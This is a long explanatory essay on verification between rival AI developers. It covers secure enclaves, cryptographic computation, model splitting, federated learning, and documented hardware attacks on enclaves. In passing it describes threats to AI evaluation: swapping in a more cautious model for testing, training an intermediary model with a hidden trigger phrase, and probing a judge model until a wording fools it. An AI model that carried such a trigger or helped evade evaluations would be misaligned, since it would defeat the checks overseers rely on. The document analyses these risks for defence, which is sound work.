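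A company that discovers a flaw also has to stop trusting the old version. Otherwise an attacker could run the flawed version again, obtain a genuine report for it and ask for the key. To prevent this, A would have to remove the old version's hash from the list of programs its key server responds to.

The report may also cover less than the parties assume. Chen and colleagues note that many systems mainly measure what is in memory at startup and omit important parts, such as files the operating system loads later. An administrator who could log in after the check could change the program without changing the report. Trask, Messing and colleagues therefore want enclaves to disable remote login, and even the keyboard and screen.

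### Genuine enclave, false inputs

An enclave can't verify that the model it receives is the one A plans to sell. A could submit a more cautious version, get a good safety score and release a different one. B could also cheat by submitting questions it knows A's model will fail and calling them a fair sample.

The enclave could partly protect against A swapping the audited model for another by including a hash of the weights in the signed result. If A later ran its public service in an enclave too, customers could check that the service used weights with the same hash. Most developers would be reluctant to accept this, since they often update their models and each update would need a new test. Beers and Toner list protection against such swaps among the features that OpenMined could add in future.

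Data is harder to check. An enclave can count a hospital's chest scans, look for duplicates and measure whether training on them improves a model, without showing the scans to anyone. These checks would catch a hospital that sent 5,000 scans after promising 50,000, but would be much less likely to catch one that had mislabelled a few hundred tumours as healthy tissue, because the correct diagnosis isn't in the file.

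## The case for cryptography and divided control

Two developers who use an enclave don't have to trust each other, but both have to trust the company that made the chip. If they use an intermediary, they have to trust its staff. Some researchers think rivals don't need an enclave or an intermediary. Cryptography lets them compute a joint result from numbers that look random to each of them. Under divided control, each holds one part of an asset and can't use it without the other's part. In both cases, no third party has a complete secret that it could leak or hand to a government.

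Many cryptographic methods are safe as long as the parties don't combine the numbers they hold. Rivalry even helps here, because a company doesn't want to give a competitor the numbers that would reveal its own secret.

### Multiplying two secret numbers

Secure multi-party computation is a cryptographic method that lets parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Running a language model is mostly multiplication and addition, so the basic task is to multiply a secret weight by a secret input. Suppose company A has the weight w = 3 and company B has the input x = 4.

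Each company splits its number into two random shares. They count as if on a clock with 100 hours, where 0 comes after 99. To split its 3, A picks 58 at random, keeps it, and sends B 45, because 58 + 45 = 103, which is 3 on this clock. B was equally likely to receive any number from 0 to 99 whatever A's weight was, so B learns nothing about the weight from the 45. B splits its 4 in the same way, sending 81 to A and keeping 23.

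Adding is easy because each company adds its own shares. Multiplying is harder and requires a triple, which is two random numbers and their product, here 5, 7 and 35. Somebody prepares the triple in advance and gives each company only a share of each number.

| | Value (known to neither company in full, except its own input) | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | 58 | 45 |
| Input | 4 | 81 | 23 |
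| First random number | 5 | 62 | 43 |
| Second random number | 7 | 19 | 88 |
| Their product | 35 | 90 | 45 |

1. Each company subtracts its share of the 5 from its share of the weight. A gets 58 − 62 = −4 and B gets 45 − 43 = 2. They tell each other these results and add them, which gives −2, or 3 − 5.
2. They do the same with the input and the 7. A gets 62 and B gets −65, which add up to −3, or 4 − 7.
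3. Both companies now know −2 and −3. B still can't work out the weight, because it doesn't know that the number subtracted from it was 5. A can't work out the input, because it doesn't know the 7.
4. The weight is 5 − 2 and the input is 7 − 3, so their product is 35 − (2 × 7) − (3 × 5) + (2 × 3) = 35 − 14 − 15 + 6 = 12.

Each company does this last sum with its own shares, because neither can do it directly. A calculates 90 − (2 × 19) − (3 × 62) + 6 = −128, which is 72 on the clock. B leaves out the 6 so that they count it only once, and calculates 45 − (2 × 88) − (3 × 43) = −260, which is 40 on the clock. Adding 72 and 40 gives 112, or 12 on the clock.

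The companies should keep these two shares separate as they use them in the next calculation. If A learned that the product was 12, it could divide by its own weight and find B's input. The companies combine only the shares of the final result, such as a test score.

### Who prepares the random numbers

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) describes a fast system of this kind but assumes that a dealer prepares the random numbers, which brings back a limited intermediary. The dealer never sees the weight, but if it told B the 5, B could calculate −2 + 5 = 3. Companies can avoid the dealer by using other cryptographic methods to make the triples together, but this takes more work.

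They also need fresh random numbers for every multiplication. If A used the same 5 to hide a second weight of 8, B would see −2 and then 3, and know that the second weight was larger than the first by 5.

Cheating is a more serious problem for rivals. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems for running models privately. Most are designed for parties that follow the agreed steps, even if they try to learn what they can from the numbers they see. But a competitor might break the rules. B could, for example, add 1 to one of its shares and spoil A's test result. Cryptographers know how to detect this, but the checks add substantial overhead.

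### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets one party calculate with numbers it can't read. In a toy version, B chooses the secret key 101. To hide its input of 4, B adds a random multiple of the key, say 57 × 101, and sends A the result, 5,761. A multiplies this by its weight of 3 and returns 17,283. B divides by 101 and keeps the remainder, 12.

This version would be easy to break. Practical schemes are much more complicated, and each multiplication uses up part of a limited allowance that the computer has to restore through a slow refreshing step. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe another difficulty in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*. The usual scheme can only add and multiply, so they have to replace the model's other operations, such as division, with approximations built from those two.

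For a secret test, B could encrypt its questions and send them to A, whose model would answer them without A being able to read them. A's weights would stay on its own machines. But the system from Fan and colleagues protects only the questions and treats the weights as public, so it doesn't guarantee that B learns nothing about the weights. B would also receive every answer instead of just a score. An encrypted answer also doesn't prove that A used the agreed model, whereas an enclave signs a report of which program it ran.

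### The cost of running a language model

The most recent measurements are for 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. Fan and colleagues needed 366.4 seconds to process 128 encrypted tokens on one H100 chip. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported doing it in about a quarter of that time.

| Method | Chips | Tokens processed | Time |
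|---|---|---|---|
| Secure multi-party computation (Ma and colleagues) | Two, one for each party | 64 | 10.6 seconds |
| Homomorphic encryption (You and colleagues) | One H100 | 128 | 94.5 seconds |
| Homomorphic encryption (You and colleagues) | Eight H100s | 128 | 25.3 seconds |

The first row excludes the preparation, which produced 160 gigabytes of single-use random data. Ma and colleagues also assume by default that the weights are public and only the input is secret. Hiding the weights too would add overhead.

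These speeds would be good enough for some tests of small models. If B had 1,000 multiple-choice questions of 128 tokens each, and A's model answered each with a single letter, the eight H100s would finish in about seven hours.

Das and colleagues found that the largest model anyone had run with full cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, a record set in 2024, while the largest public models had more than a trillion. They extrapolated that, for a model with 70 billion parameters, the fastest of the leading methods would take about 115 seconds per token and the slowest several hours, compared with tens of milliseconds without protection. Sending the random material for the fastest method over a good local network would take another 20 minutes.

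Today's models often write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If a 70-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 tokens for each of B's 1,000 questions, the fastest method would need 115 million seconds, or more than three and a half years, on one set of machines. Renting more machines would shorten the time but would not lower the total cost.

Distance adds to the delay, because the parties exchange messages throughout the calculation. For BERT, a small language model from 2018, Ma and colleagues measured 1.1 seconds in their laboratory and estimated 9.9 seconds over a long-distance connection. Adding parties also slows the calculation. *Federated Inference* (2026) reports one set of experiments with small models in which five parties took 2.5 to 3.7 times as long as two.

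The costs may keep falling, but progress is hard to measure. Das and colleagues compared every pair of the 62 systems and found only one pair whose published results were directly comparable. The other pairs differed in the model, the security assumptions or which costs they counted. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to check AI services, rates cryptography's guarantees as the strongest of any method it covers, but notes that the model's provider has to agree to run it, so a rival can't impose it from outside.

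Cryptography is much more practical for small, exact tasks. For instance, the three developers whose copier paid them all with the same card could find that card without an intermediary by using private set intersection, which reveals only the entries that two lists share. They would still need to limit what each could enter, because a dishonest developer could add guesses to its list to find out who a rival's customers are.

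### Splitting a model

Rivals can also divide a model between them. Martic, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind studied this in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018) as an alternative to cryptography that requires less computation. A neural network processes its input in layers, so company A could hold the first layer and company B the rest. To use the model, A runs the input through its layer and sends the result to B, which completes the calculation. During training, B also sends back the corrections that A needs to adjust its layer. Either company can stop the other from using the model by refusing to take part.

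This requires only slightly more resources than ordinary training, and it addresses control over later use, which most other arrangements leave to contracts. If A and B fall out, neither has a working model.

But one of them may be able to rebuild the missing part. A could fill the gap with random numbers and retrain the model, starting from the layers it already has. Martic and colleagues tested this by erasing one part of an image-recognition model at a time and retraining it. Recovering the full performance took about 40% as much training as the original model, and an attacker willing to accept somewhat worse results often needed much less.

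Suppose A and B spent $100 million training a joint model. By this measure, A could replace B's part for about $40 million, so the split protects B only if A expects to earn less than that from having the model to itself. The true cost may be lower, because Martic and colleagues tried only a few retraining methods and thought faster ones probably existed.

Giving B a larger part wouldn't necessarily make the model harder to rebuild, because the difficulty depended much more on the type of the missing parameters and their position in the network than on their number. Models trained to play video games were harder to complete than image models, because an attacker with only part of the model couldn't use it to produce useful practice games. Rebuilding became much easier when the attacker had a store of games the trained model had already played.

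These results may not apply to AI developers today, for two reasons. The experiments used image and game models that predate the era of large language models. They also gave the attacker all the training data, while rivals who each kept their own data secret would be harder to replace. However, each party in a split model sees the numbers that pass between the parts. Das and colleagues cite recent attacks that reconstructed private inputs from such numbers, or recovered weights that a defender had shuffled to hide them. Reuel and colleagues still list shared control of a model among the open problems in AI governance.

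### Changing the parts so that they no longer fit

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for models split among many participants. The defence is meant to stop someone from collecting all the parts by joining repeatedly under new names and receiving a different part each time.

Their system regularly changes neighbouring parts in ways that cancel out. For example, if one part multiplies its input by 2 and the next by 3, the system could change the 2 to 10 and the 3 to 0.6. Together the parts still multiply by 6, but someone who saved the old first part and later obtained the new second part would multiply by only 1.2.

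In tests on models with up to about a billion parameters, a change every 30 seconds made the model run 3% slower. An attacker who joined parts from different times and retrained them needed at least 60% as much training text as starting from scratch would require. That is better protection than Martic and colleagues found, although the experiments differ too much for a direct comparison.

The defence suits a large group in which nobody holds more than a small share. It gives little protection to two rivals who each hold half a model, since each always has an up-to-date half and can spend as long as it likes trying to retrain the other half.

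### Training together without moving the data

In federated learning, several sites train one model together by exchanging model updates, while each site keeps its own data. Suppose the model has a single weight of 10. Training on site A's data would raise it by 2, and training on site B's data would raise it by 6. A coordinator averages the two updates and sends both sites the new weight of 14, and the process repeats.

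The updates can reveal something about the data, so participants often use secure aggregation to hide them from the coordinator. Suppose participant A's update is 2 and participant B's is 6, and they agree on a random number, say 50. A adds it to its update and sends 52, while B subtracts it and sends −44. The coordinator adds these and gets 8, the correct total, without learning either update.

This hides much less from the participants themselves when there are only two. A can subtract its own contribution of 2 from the total of 8 and find that B contributed 6. In a pool of ten companies, A would learn only the combined update of the other nine. Federated learning therefore works better for a whole industry than for a pair of rivals.

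Training a model this way also gives every participant the shared model, so two frontier developers would have the same product to sell. Drug companies and banks have less to fear because they compete to sell medicines and accounts, and use the model only as a tool.

### Ten drug companies

The MELLODDY project (2019–2022) is one of the largest tests of federated learning between competitors. Ten pharmaceutical companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and GSK, trained a model to predict how chemical compounds behave, such as whether they act on a particular protein. Together the companies had more than 2.6 billion confidential measurements of more than 21 million compounds, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

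*Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that each company kept its data under its own control and exchanged only secure updates to the model. The companies also kept secret how similar their compounds were, since similarity could show that two of them were working on the same kind of drug. This secrecy made it difficult to test the model fairly, because a compound in one company's test set might also appear in another's training data and make the model seem better than it was. The companies therefore needed a common rule for dividing compounds between training and testing that each could apply without seeing the others' lists.

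All ten companies gained slightly. On one measure of accuracy, the shared model closed 4% of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one, and on another it closed 2%. A company whose own model scored 0.70 out of 1 on the first measure would have reached about 0.71 with the shared one. The range of compounds for which the model could make confident predictions grew more, by a median of 12%.

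Even a small improvement can be valuable in an industry where a failed drug may cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But the result suggests that pooling ten times as much data may not produce a model ten times as good. The companies already had large datasets of their own, and they had measured different things in different ways.

MELLODDY also needed a lot of central coordination. The companies had to convert their data into a common format and use a shared platform to combine their updates. No company had to show its raw data to the others or to the platform operator, but all ten had to trust the software they ran on that data.

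Drug companies have continued to build such pools. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes TuneLab, through which Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its models in exchange for training the models on their data. The coordinator is a large drug company, which the smaller ones apparently accept because they get tools they couldn't build alone. Five companies are also testing federated learning on biologic drugs, such as antibodies, in a pilot called FAITE.

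### Banks that look for the same criminals

Banks have a strong reason to cooperate against fraud, because a criminal blocked by one bank can move to another. Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, tested federated learning with 13 banks, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo. The shared model was twice as effective at spotting fraud as one trained on a single bank's data, according to Payment Expert's *Swift pilots AI fraud shield as banks look for united defence* (2025).

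This is a much larger gain than MELLODDY's, but the ten million transactions in the test were synthetic. Artificial fraud may be easier to recognise than fraud by criminals who change their methods when banks catch them. Swift said its next aim was to show an effect on real fraud. The gain would probably differ between banks, since a large bank already sees more kinds of fraud than a small one.

In Swift's design, a central server organises the work and combines the banks' updates through secure aggregation, according to PYMNTS's *Google Cloud and Swift Partner on AI Model Training*. Rhino Health was to supply the main software and Capgemini to install it. The banks therefore still depend on a trusted intermediary and its suppliers, but the intermediary needs far less information than if it collected all their transactions.

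Money laundering is harder to detect with a shared model trained on each bank's separate records. Suppose a criminal sends $9,000 from bank A to bank B, then to bank C and back to A. Each bank sees an ordinary payment, and the model may miss the circle. The banks also need to connect the payments, for example by comparing disguised account numbers.

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, examined this problem in Project Aurora, using synthetic payments to compare banks that worked alone with banks that combined their information within a country or across borders. The banks that cooperated detected more laundering networks and raised fewer false alarms. The project tested both centralised and decentralised arrangements, so its results support pooling in general more than doing without a central party. Like Swift's trial, it couldn't show how much real crime a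 working system would catch.

### An AI model as the third party

Cryptography needs exact instructions, so two developers can use it to compare lists of payment cards but not to find out whether they have described the same security flaw in different words. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) suggest giving questions like the second to an AI model in what they call a Trusted Capable Model Environment.

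The developers would first agree on the model, its instructions, and its permitted inputs and outputs. The model would then read both descriptions, answer only "yes" or "no", and retain nothing. A human expert could make the same comparison, but might later work for one of the developers and remember both flaws.

Shumailov and colleagues also propose using a model to inspect secret code. When AVERI tested Gemini in an enclave, AVERI could not see some of Google's code. A public model could have read that code and reported whether it broke any agreed rule, without showing the code to AVERI. They call this only a "soft guarantee", because the model might miss something.

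The main objection to using a model as the intermediary is that the parties have to trust it. A cryptographer can prove that a protocol hides an input under stated assumptions, but nobody can yet prove that a language model will interpret a question correctly or resist a trick. In a small experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash judged solutions to a colouring puzzle correctly only 35% of the time. Current models are far more capable, so simple mistakes are less of a concern, but a model could still favour one side. If one of the two developers made the model, that developer could have trained it to answer "no" whenever a description contained a certain phrase.

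If the developers chose an open-weight model, both could examine it beforehand, but either could also test wordings privately until it found one that fooled the model.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built what they describe as the first working version. They found that a model running in an enclave could still repeat private information in its answers, so they trained it to resist requests for such information and added a second program that checks each answer and rewrites any that reveal too much. These protections reduced the model's performance on other tasks by less than six percentage points.

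The system is fast enough to use because it relies on secure enclaves instead of cryptographic calculation. Its users must therefore trust the chip's maker, as well as the model and the program that checks the model's answers.

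## Can rivals trust the same chip?

Every enclave test between rivals depends on a chip that works as its maker promised. Defenders of enclaves think this dependence is worth accepting. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that an enclave separates the company that runs a chip, the company that secures it, and the customer whose data it processes. Two AI developers that distrust each other can both trust Intel or AMD. The maker never needs to see their weights or test questions, and cheating one customer would put its sales to all the others at risk. NVIDIA is a little less neutral because it also builds the Nemotron models.

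Critics answer that the machine's host, the chip's maker and the maker's government can each defeat an enclave. There is now strong evidence that hosts can. The case against makers and governments rests mostly on what they could do, because there is no public record of a maker misusing its keys.

### Four attacks with cheap equipment

Between autumn 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that can be carried out after brief physical access to a server. Intel (2025) credits WireTap to researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM to researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how the WireTap team extended its work to newer machines. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), a later paper co-written by a researcher at Google, presents a different attack on the same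 machines.

All four attacks need a small device attached to the server's memory. DDR4 is the older generation of that memory and DDR5 is the newer one. The cost figures for WireTap and Battering RAM come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by a developer who works with enclaves, and from KU Leuven.

| Attack | Access | Equipment | Servers affected | What the researchers obtained |
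|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (autumn 2025) | Less than 45 minutes with the machine | Under $1,000 | Intel, DDR4 | Keys that sign attestation reports |
| Battering RAM (autumn 2025) | Limited physical access | Under €50 | Intel and AMD, DDR4 | On Intel, the power to read and change protected memory |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | About 15 minutes, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD, DDR5 | An Intel signing key, and keys from inside a protected AMD machine |
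| DDRop (September 2026) | One brief visit, plus control of the host's software | $159 in parts | Intel and AMD, DDR5 | On Intel, protected memory and forged reports |

Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron.

TEE.fail is the most worrying of these for AI developers. Chuang and colleagues took the key from a machine that had Intel's highest trust rating, then used it to sign reports for programs that ran with no protection. They also passed off an NVIDIA report from another computer as coming from their own. The attack didn't touch the AI chip, but a developer that checked both reports would have sent its weights to an unprotected machine.

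In the default mode of Intel's enclaves, De Meulemeester and colleagues also used DDRop to read a victim's memory and then restored the original data, so the victim's attestation report still looked normal.

Intel and AMD don't plan to fix the underlying weakness in the affected chips. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers had stronger memory encryption, but they covered only up to 512 megabytes. Server chips have to protect as much as a terabyte, and Intel gave up some of the protection to cover that much memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel says that no software update can change the responsible part of the chip. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) says that waiting for better hardware is unrealistic for now.

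The makers mainly reply that they never promised protection against physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same and announces no fix. In response to the two earlier attacks, Intel recommended a stronger memory setting on newer chips, which helps against Battering RAM, but De Meulemeester and colleagues could still forge a report with that setting on. Intel also advised customers to find out how well the owner of a machine guards it.

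Schneier objects that physical access is the threat enclaves are supposed to stop. Intel and AMD both exclude physical attacks from what their enclaves protect against, and Intel did warn of this in a 2021 technical paper. But a developer that wants an enclave because it distrusts the machine's owner needs protection from physical attacks.

### Attacks that need only software

A host can also attack some chips without opening the machine. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with AMD's current type of enclave. They needed full control of the host's software, which the owner of a machine always has. *Mior* (September 2026) described another software attack on AMD enclaves that lets a host read and change protected memory or forge reports. *SKYFALL* also recovers data from AMD's protected machines.

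Model weights can leak in similar ways. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted weights from an enclave.

Makers do accept responsibility for software flaws and can often repair them. In August 2026, Intel (2026) released updates for several flaws in its enclave firmware, the software built into the chip. A developer can refuse to send secrets to a machine without the latest update. Updates help less with AMD's Milan chips, because part of the flaw is in code that AMD can't change after manufacture.

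### A rival's own building

The big cloud companies guard their data centres well. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical security at Google. An intruder with a $159 device would have to get past all of them, and an employee would have to use it without colleagues noticing. De Meulemeester and colleagues still list rogue technicians and anyone who tampers with a server during delivery as possible attackers.

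A rival with the machine in its own building faces none of these obstacles. Its engineers already have physical access, can buy identical machines to practise on, and can take months. The company can also keep any failed attempts secret.

As with contracts, the expected penalty deters theft only if it exceeds the gain. Suppose a secret model is worth 100 to a thief and the penalty for stealing it is 300. A cloud company with a 50% chance of being caught faces an expected penalty of 150, which is more than the model is worth to it. If a rival running the chip in its own building has only a 5% chance of being caught, its expected penalty falls to 15 and theft becomes worthwhile.

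The same chip can therefore be good enough for one host and useless for another. A hospital that runs a developer's model on its own premises also has physical access to the chip, but it has little use for stolen weights and a lot to lose from a scandal. A competing AI company could use the weights immediately.

Attestation doesn't show the developer which of these hosts it is dealing with, because the signed report identifies the code that is running but not where it is running. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways to tie a report to a particular connection, and none stopped an attacker from redirecting a customer's data to a different machine. A rival could therefore show a developer a genuine report from a guarded data centre and receive the weights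 in its own laboratory.

### When a key leaks

A thief who steals a chip's signing key can forge reports for a machine that has no protection. Suppose A agrees to send its weights to any machine with a validly signed report from one of the maker's chips, and the maker has sold a million chips. If each chip has a one-in-a-million chance of having its key stolen, the chance that a thief has at least one key, which is enough to fool A, is about 63%. If A accepts reports from only one named chip, the chance is one in a million, or higher if the chip belongs to a rival who is trying to break it.

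Makers try to limit the damage by changing keys with each update. AMD's chips start from a root secret and pass it repeatedly through a hash function, which is easy to compute forwards and practically impossible to reverse. In a simplified example with far fewer steps than the real process, the chip hashes the root secret once to get the key for version 3 of the firmware, hashes that key to get the version 2 key, and hashes again to get the version 1 key. A thief who steals the version 2 key can compute the version 1 key but not the version 3 key, so updating to version 3 locks the thief out.

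Shen and Qin obtained the root secret, which can be used to compute the key for every firmware version, including versions that AMD hasn't released yet. A customer that insisted on the newest firmware would still accept their forged reports.

If a chip's key leaks, the maker can cancel the chip's certificate, and then nobody should accept that chip's reports. But the maker has to learn of the leak first. The university researchers told Intel and AMD what they had found, whereas an intelligence agency would probably keep its findings secret. Cancelling a certificate also doesn't protect weights that a developer has already sent.

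Sharing one secret among many machines makes a leak worse. Chuang and colleagues attacked the Secret Network, a blockchain whose machines all hold the same master key. By breaking into the enclave of one machine, they obtained the key that protected the data on all of them.

### What a maker could do with its keys

Sakurai says that a chip's maker knows either its signing key or the secret behind it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes this as almost certain, but also as speculative. AMD's own system suggests the same, because its online service supplies certificates to match a chip's firmware version even though each new version gives the chip a different key. That would be hard to do for chips already sold unless AMD had kept the secrets or something derived from them.

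But a maker could cheat even if it had deleted every chip's secret. Customers trust any key that carries the maker's certificate, so the maker could generate a key, certify it and use it to impersonate a chip that was never made. It could also sign a harmful firmware update, which genuine chips would accept.

To steal a model, a thief with a false identity still has to receive the data. Usually the host has to help, or someone has to redirect the connection. Trask, Messing and colleagues consider collusion between a cloud company and a chip maker unlikely, and they are probably right for commercial partners. Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, argues that no cloud company would order its staff to steal from customers, because a single whistleblower could ruin the business.

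### What a government could demand

A government with authority over both companies could order them to cooperate and forbid them to tell anyone. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives the example of national security letters, which are secret demands for records. The US government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The paper probably overstates what these letters can do, because the law limits them to certain records, such as customers' names and billing data. A demand for signing keys would need another legal basis.

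In 2013 the FBI wanted to monitor one account at Lavabit, a small email provider, and obtained court orders requiring the company to hand over the private key that protected all its customers' connections. Lavabit's founder shut the company down, and an appeals court later upheld the penalty for resisting the orders. The law is less clear on whether the government can force a company to make something new. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so no higher court decided the question.

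A Chinese maker would be no safer, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work.

The risk of sharing a chip depends on who the rivals are. The US government can already give orders to OpenAI and Anthropic directly, so relying on an American chip adds little risk for either. A Chinese developer using an American chip in an American data centre would be relying on a maker and a host that are both under a rival state's authority.

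### NVIDIA, Beijing and Washington

This worry became a public dispute on 31 July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. NVIDIA had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator noted that American legislators wanted tracking features in exported chips. It also said American experts had revealed that NVIDIA already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely.

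NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, denied that they contain kill switches and argued that hackers could exploit any hidden control. He gave the example of the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993. The government would have kept copies of the chip's keys, and researchers soon found flaws in it.

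The regulator's announcement gave no technical evidence, and China had a commercial reason to discourage purchases, since it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. The accusation is therefore weak evidence about what is in the H20, but it does show how hard such a claim is to disprove. NVIDIA can't show a suspicious customer that tens of billions of transistors contain nothing hidden, and it had its own commercial reason to deny the charge.

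US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require location checks on exported AI chips so that officials could detect smuggling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how a check might work. Servers around the world send the chip a message, and the chip sends back a signed reply. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

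A location check isn't a kill switch and need not reveal anything about the chip's work. But it relies on the same kind of secret key as attestation, so someone who extracted the key could leave a small computer in Singapore to answer the check's messages while the chip ran in another country.

Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025. That December, NVIDIA said it was developing a monitoring service that could show where a customer's chips were, but only if the customer chose to install it. The company repeated that it had no way to switch the chips off. A voluntary service is easier for foreign buyers to accept, but a smuggler would not install it. Washington would like more control over chips after export, while Beijing wants proof that no such control exists.

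### Open designs

An open design would let both sides look for hidden functions. Google and several partners launched OpenTitan in 2019 to publish a complete design for a root-of-trust chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA followed in 2022 with Caliptra, a root of trust that chipmakers can build into a larger processor or AI chip.

Caliptra also reduces the maker's power over keys. After delivery, the machine's owner can add its own random secret, from which the chip derives a second identity. If A records this identity when a neutral host sets up the machine, the maker can't imitate it later from its own files. This doesn't help if the host is A's rival, because then the rival supplies the secret.

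Publishing a chip's design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) warns that an untrusted manufacturer can compromise a root of trust, and that a central security chip may not detect malicious parts elsewhere in the system. NVIDIA and AMD rely on TSMC in Taiwan to make their most advanced chips, so rivals sharing those chips have to trust TSMC as well as the designer.

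Open roots of trust such as Caliptra wouldn't have stopped the four physical attacks either. Caliptra can prove a chip's identity and check the software it starts with, but the attacks exploited the encryption of the server's main memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes plans for a complete open enclave. The signing chip alone would take a four-year research programme, and the rest of the enclave still needs a feasibility study.

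### Two makers at once

Many AI enclaves already require reports from two makers rather than one, with Intel attesting the ordinary processor and NVIDIA the AI chip. TEE.fail shows that this isn't enough, because each maker vouches for a different part of the machine and a thief needs to defeat only one part.

Suppose each of two makers has an independent 5% chance of failing. The risk is 0.25% if a thief has to defeat both, but 9.75% if defeating either is enough, which is worse than the 5% risk of relying on one maker. To get the lower figure, A would have to split its secret so that neither machine ever held all of it. That requires the secure multi-party computation described earlier, which is still far too slow for the largest models.

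Using chips from two makers is more useful for checking results than for keeping assets secret. The US and China could run the same safety test on an American chip and a Chinese chip and compare the scores. If one chip had been rigged to alter its score, the scores would differ. But each chip would hold the whole model and all the test questions, so this works best when the assets aren't very secret.

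### Neutral hosts

If the host is the weak point, rivals can choose a host that has no use for their secrets. Sakurai proposes that the organisation in charge of a machine issue a certificate for its processor's unique number. A developer would check this certificate along with the usual report to learn who runs the machine. In tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds. Intel has designed a similar certificate for its own chips.

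This would stop a rival from passing off a machine in its laboratory as one in Google's data centre. It wouldn't stop Google from attacking its own machine, a case Sakurai leaves out of scope. A neutral host is therefore another trusted intermediary, but cheating is harder for it than for the testers discussed earlier. It would have to exploit a software flaw or send someone to tamper with a server, rather than simply open a file.

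Many blockchain companies used to let anyone with a valid attestation report join their networks. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response to WireTap and TEE.fail either already had other checks on who ran its machines or added them. These companies had money at stake and reason to defend their original design, so their move away from it is good evidence that attestation alone isn't enough against an unknown host.

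American competitors can find a suitable host fairly easily, although the cloud providers Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop AI models themselves. Rival states would have to agree on a country as well as a company, so they would need a mutually trusted data centre.

### Sealed machines

An enclosure that detects tampering could protect a machine even in a rival's building. Banks already keep their most important cryptographic keys in small devices that erase the keys if someone tries to break in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an enclosure for AI chips that would destroy the chip if it detected an intrusion. It estimated in 2024 that one version of the surrounding system could probably be designed and tested in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips.

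AMD announced tamper-resistant chips on 12 November 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. The chips belong to its Versal line, not the server processors that the researchers attacked. This suggests that chipmakers can offer more physical protection when customers will pay for it.

A large AI server is much harder to seal than a bank's device because it needs a lot of cooling, many cables and regular repairs. The enclosure has to distinguish those repairs from tampering. It would also have to cover the memory, where the recent attacks began. Even a seal that protects against the host doesn't protect against the maker or its government.

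### What would settle the dispute

The question about hosts is the easiest to test. A maker could put secret files in sealed servers and give them to skilled teams for a year, with a large reward for anyone who extracts a file. The teams should work in their own laboratories and have spare machines to practise on, as a rival would. A successful attack would show that the machine isn't safe in a rival's building. If every team failed, that would be encouraging, but a government laboratory might still succeed.

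To check the factory, each side could pick chips at random from a shipment, take them apart and compare them with an open design. If 1% of the chips had a hidden change, a sample of 100 would include at least one altered chip 63% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 95% of the time. The check would work only if the inspectors could recognise the change, which nobody has shown is possible for a chip as complex as NVIDIA's.

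Chip makers could settle part of the argument about keys by publishing how they create and store each chip's secret key and entering every chip's certificate in a public log. Website certificates have been logged this way since the 2010s, after hackers broke into the Dutch company DigiNotar and issued false certificates for Google. If developers accepted only chips in the log, a maker could no longer secretly certify a fake one. It could still hand over a real chip's key if it had kept a copy, so outside auditors would need to confirm that it hadn't.

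No test can show what a government will order next year. Two American developers already bear most of that risk. An American and a Chinese developer could trust the same chip only if neither government controlled both the chip's maker and its host, and if whatever the maker could still do wasn't enough to expose the model.

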